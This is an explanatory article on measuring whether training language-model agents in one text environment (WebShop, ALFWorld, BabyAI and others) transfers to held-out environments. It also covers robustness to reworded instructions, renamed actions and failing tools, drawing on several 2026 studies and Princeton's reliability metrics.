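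The benchmark can no longer show which of the best models learns fastest, because GPT-6.2 has reached the maximum score. DiG-bench offers some evidence that other games still could. Prime Agent, a commercial harness, had helped Opus 5 score 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it gave the model no measurable advantage over the basic harness on DiG-bench's two hardest tiers. All the models tested in the basic harness managed only 9 of the 20 games in those tiers between them. Battleday and colleagues had sorted the games by how hard models found them, which partly explains the low scores in the top tiers. They also finished testing in August, before GPT-6 came out.

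## Training language-model agents in some environments and testing them in others

Outside researchers can't see what a commercial model was trained on, but they can take an openly available model and train it further on tasks they choose. They use reinforcement learning in one environment, such as a simulated web shop, and compare the model's scores in other environments before and after this training. This ensures that the test environments were held out from the added training, but not from the model's original training.

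### Why the starting model is the baseline

A game agent usually starts with an untrained network, so random play is a reasonable baseline for it. A language model can already shop, search and follow instructions to some extent before the added training begins. Transfer therefore has to be measured as a change:

transfer = score in a held-out environment after training − score of the same model there before training

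Earlier knowledge contributes to both scores, so much of its effect cancels out even if nobody knows where the model got it.

Comparing a trained model with the wrong baseline can make a loss look like a gain. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The model almost never succeeded at first, but a short course of reinforcement learning in WebShop raised its success rate to 34.4 per cent. The team then trained this model in ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores, and its WebShop success rate fell by 19.2 points to 15.2 per cent. Comparing the final model with the original Llama would make the ALFWorld training appear to have raised WebShop success by about 15 points.

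### Training in one of five environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, built a full transfer table for two open models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model in each of five text environments:

- WebShop
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine
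- TextCraft, where it crafts items as in the game Minecraft
- ALFWorld
- BabyAI, where it carries out instructions in a grid world

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Xi and colleagues then tested every copy in all five environments, with eight attempts per task. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores out of 100. The last column gives the average change in the four environments each copy had not trained in.

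| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | – |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 | +3.13 |
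| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

The last row works out as follows. Training in BabyAI raised the BabyAI score by 21.79 points. The changes elsewhere were:

- WebShop: 10.25 − 28.59 = −18.34
- SearchQA: 29.41 − 31.19 = −1.78
- TextCraft: 39.25 − 33.63 = +5.62
- ALFWorld: 28.13 − 26.56 = +1.57

average held-out change = (−18.34 − 1.78 + 5.62 + 1.57) / 4 = −3.23

The average makes the damage look mild, but the model lost almost two-thirds of its WebShop score and improved slightly in two other environments.

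Across all five kinds of training, held-out scores rose by an average of 3.32 points for the smaller model and 3.44 for the larger one. In the environments where the copies had trained, the average gains were about 51 and 41 points. Most of the larger model's held-out gain comes from BabyAI, an easy target where every copy trained elsewhere improved. Without BabyAI, the average gain is only 1.65 points.

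Transfer was much stronger between tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The hard tasks use the same shop and controls as the easy ones.

### What helped and what did harm

The largest held-out gain was 18.48 points in WebShop after training in SearchQA. Transcripts suggest the gain came from learning to search for key details and pick them out of the results, a skill both environments reward. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar.

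Of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and held-out environment, 12 ended in a lower score. Xi and colleagues attribute the lower scores after training in BabyAI to that environment's practice of listing the available actions at every step. They argue that the model came to depend on the list and then chose invalid actions in environments without one. This is plausible for the larger model, but the smaller one gained 13.06 points in WebShop after the same training, so the list can't be the whole explanation. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

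Transfer to ALFWorld was difficult. Training in SearchQA lowered the larger model's ALFWorld score by 9.81 points. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", so an agent that gets the format wrong receives no hint about how to fix it.

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, in all 20 possible orders. The model mostly kept what it had learned in the first environment. After WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.50 in TextCraft, slightly more than after training there alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. But training in BabyAI still hurt performance in environments the model had not trained in. Adding it after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.30 to 23.0.

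Training on a mixture of all five environments gave good results in each, about as good as training on them one after another. However, this left none of the five held out for testing, so the model's scores are not evidence of how well it would perform in a new environment.

### Which training environment does the least damage

Liu and colleagues distinguish in-domain tests, which use new tasks from the training environment, from cross-domain tests, which use only environments the agent was not trained in. These environments may differ substantially from the training environments in what the agent observes, what it can do and how its surroundings respond. The team trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in the other three.

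Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Llama could do almost nothing in SciWorld, so they prepared a second starting model by supervised training, teaching it to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. "Held-out" environments in this study are therefore those left out of the reinforcement learning that followed.

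The table shows the results for this second starting model. Changes are in percentage points, and the last two columns describe the training environment.

| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other three | Characters per observation | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
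| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All 12 held-out scores fell in Liu and colleagues' study, whereas most rose in Xi and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' model had already practised in three of the four environments and so had more specific skills to lose. The two teams also used different models.

Two properties of the training environment were associated with smaller losses. The first, which Liu and colleagues call state information richness, is how much the agent has to read at each step, measured in characters. They measure the second, planning complexity, by the number of steps in an episode, counting every failed episode as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both. WebShop needs little planning, and ALFWorld gives the agent little to read.

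Training environments that were more realistic or more similar to the test environment did not always lead to better transfer. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld success rate from 18.0 to 10.0 per cent. After training on Sokoban's abstract grid, the rate was 13.0 per cent.

Four environments are too few to establish a general rule, and Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as indicative. The measure of planning, episode length, also counts failures as 50 steps, so it largely reflects how often the model fails. Ranking the four environments by episode length gives the same order as ranking them by the starting model's failure rate. The finding could therefore mean only that it is better to train where the model still has a lot to learn.

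The size of the gain may also explain the differences in loss, since the ALFWorld model gained most in training and lost most elsewhere. To test this, the team trained the Sokoban model longer, until its gain in Sokoban reached 68.4 points. Its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, which is less than the ALFWorld model's 6.7 but no better than the WebShop model's loss. The training environment seems to matter, but less than the first comparison suggested.

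### Changes to the training

The team then directly increased the amount of text the agents had to read by adding irrelevant details to the observations in about half of the training episodes. In ALFWorld, for example, they might add that the wall is blue. For the second starting model trained in WebShop, this raised the average held-out success rate from 13.3 to 17.7 per cent, almost back to the 18.0 per cent it had before training. The gain was only about one percentage point for models trained in ALFWorld and Sokoban.

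This experiment is stronger evidence than the ranking because the task stayed the same. It doesn't show that the length of the observations made the difference, since the model may have benefited from practice at ignoring distractions. The text must also be chosen carefully. If it described a monitor in the ALFWorld house displaying a WebShop page, as the team suggests as one option, WebShop would no longer be fully held out.

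Supervised training before reinforcement learning helped preserve performance in the environments it covered, which included WebShop but not Sokoban. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the first starting model's success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent, while that of the second, which had received the supervised training, fell only from 38.3 to 34.0. In Sokoban, the second model lost more. Reinforcement learning in WebShop left the first model's Sokoban success rate practically unchanged, at 12.8 per cent, but cut the second's from 14.1 to 9.0.

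Letting the model write out its reasoning before each action also helped in most held-out tests. After training in ALFWorld, the second model succeeded in WebShop 30.5 per cent of the time with reasoning and 1.0 per cent without. The models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so it is unclear whether the benefit came from reasoning during training or during the test.

### Renamed actions

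A new environment changes the task, the observations and the available actions at once. Other studies keep the task the same and change one part of the setting, as robotics researchers do when they move a camera or a lamp.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, changed only the names of the actions, first to synonyms and then to meaningless symbols. Each action kept a description of what it does. They were mainly interested in models trained with supervised learning on recordings of a stronger model at work.

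One of these, AgentLM-14B, scored 61.2 in WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5 respectively. Models trained on recordings often kept trying to use the old names. But GPT-5-mini's score also fell, from 36.2 to 1.3, when the names were symbols, so this kind of training is not the only cause of such failures.

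Renaming can even reverse the verdict on whether training helped. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on recordings from several environments, including ALFWorld.

| Action names in ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| Synonyms | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Symbols | 45.0 | 36.0 |

Training appears to have added 4.5 points with the original names, but with symbols the trained model did 9 points worse than the untrained one. These models learned by imitation, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning. Running the same test on models trained that way would show whether they do.

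### Reworded instructions, altered tools and repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a group at Princeton University, applied several such changes to 15 commercial models. The group used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. It had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, changed the names and formats in the tool interfaces, and made tools return errors with a probability of 0.2. For each change,

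robustness = success rate with the change / success rate without it, up to a maximum of 1

The group also ran each task several times under identical conditions. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of runs. The first always solves the same 60 per cent of the tasks, so its consistency is 1. The second solves every task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail on any task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier formula wrongly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so consistency scores from before the correction can't be compared with later ones.

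The next table sets the range for all 15 models on GAIA, from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, beside the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Measure | 15 models, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 12.9–79.2% | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66–1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed interfaces | 0.91–1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to tool errors | 0.62–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
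| Outcome consistency | 0.58–0.84 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

On GAIA, rewording the questions reduced agents' success more than tool errors did. The model most sensitive to wording lost a third of its successes, while 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95 per cent of theirs when tools returned errors. The Princeton group suggests that because GAIA lets agents choose their own path, a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different search. In τ-bench, by contrast, most readings lead to the same few actions.

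A ratio slightly below 1 means little. Even an agent that rewording doesn't affect would average slightly less than 1, because chance can push the ratio below 1 but not above it.

The variation between runs is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA was only 0.60, so it must have succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least four tasks in ten. But a model can also be consistent because it nearly always fails. The weakest model solved 12.9 per cent of the questions and scored 0.84 for consistency.

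Consistency improved little between generations on τ-bench. GPT-5.2 solved 60.3 per cent of the airline tasks with a consistency of 0.795, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 solved 79.5 per cent with a consistency of 0.829, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The paper describes five runs per task, but these figures exactly match three. If there were three, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the difference in consistency amounts to one task.

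### Harsher tests of tool failure

The near-perfect scores for tool errors depend on how the tools fail. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave each tool call a 40 per cent chance of going wrong, up to five times per task. Some failures produced an error message, while in others the tool returned outdated, incomplete or false data without warning. They tested seven open models on ten sets of tasks, and scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations. On one set of customer-service tasks for a shop, Qwen3 4B dropped from 71.9 to 25.2 per cent, while the much larger MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from 71.0 to 61.3 per cent.

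The team calls this test deliberately severe and used different models from the Princeton group, so the two sets of results don't conflict. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), with 15,456 test cases, also found sharp losses, especially when it altered what the tools returned. An agent can try again after an error message, but it has no reason to do so when a tool returns a plausible wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B by reinforcement learning on shop tasks with failing tools. On new shop tasks with failures, the model's success rate rose from 20.1 to 26.4 per cent. The same training added 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use, gains small enough to be due to chance. Most of what the model learned about recovering from errors seems to have been specific to the shop tasks.

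An agent's score on such a test can also drop because the test is flawed. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes a question about the capital of Brazil that the agent can answer with a tool called "country_info.capital". The altered version adds a tool called "cou_info.cap" and makes it the new correct answer, although the original tool is still on the list. An agent that sensibly chooses the clearer name would apparently lose the point.

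### Small open models and the largest ones

Researchers working with a small open model can show that specific training caused a specific change, because they can compare the model before and after training, know which environments the training included, and can repeat the training with one detail altered, as Liu and colleagues did with the irrelevant text. Both studies show that reinforcement learning in one environment can damage performance in another. A developer who tests only in the training environment would not notice this damage.

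The size of the effect in a leading model is uncertain. Training in BabyAI changed WebShop performance in opposite directions for Xi and colleagues' two models, even though they come from the same family and differ by only 4 billion parameters. The models also started with success rates below 40 per cent in most environments, so they had much more room to improve than a model that already completes nearly every task. A leading model may also train in many environments at once, which could prevent the damage from training in only one.

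Outsiders can measure the robustness of the largest models without knowing how they were trained, because the test compares a model with itself on the same task, but they can't tell why a score improved. GPT-5.5 may handle rewording in τ-bench better than GPT-5.2 because it understands requests better, or because it practised on many rewordings of similar tasks. The Princeton group suspects that developers now train for some aspects of reliability but says it cannot confirm this. A developer could answer the question by leaving one environment out of training and publishing the model's scores in that environment from before and after training.
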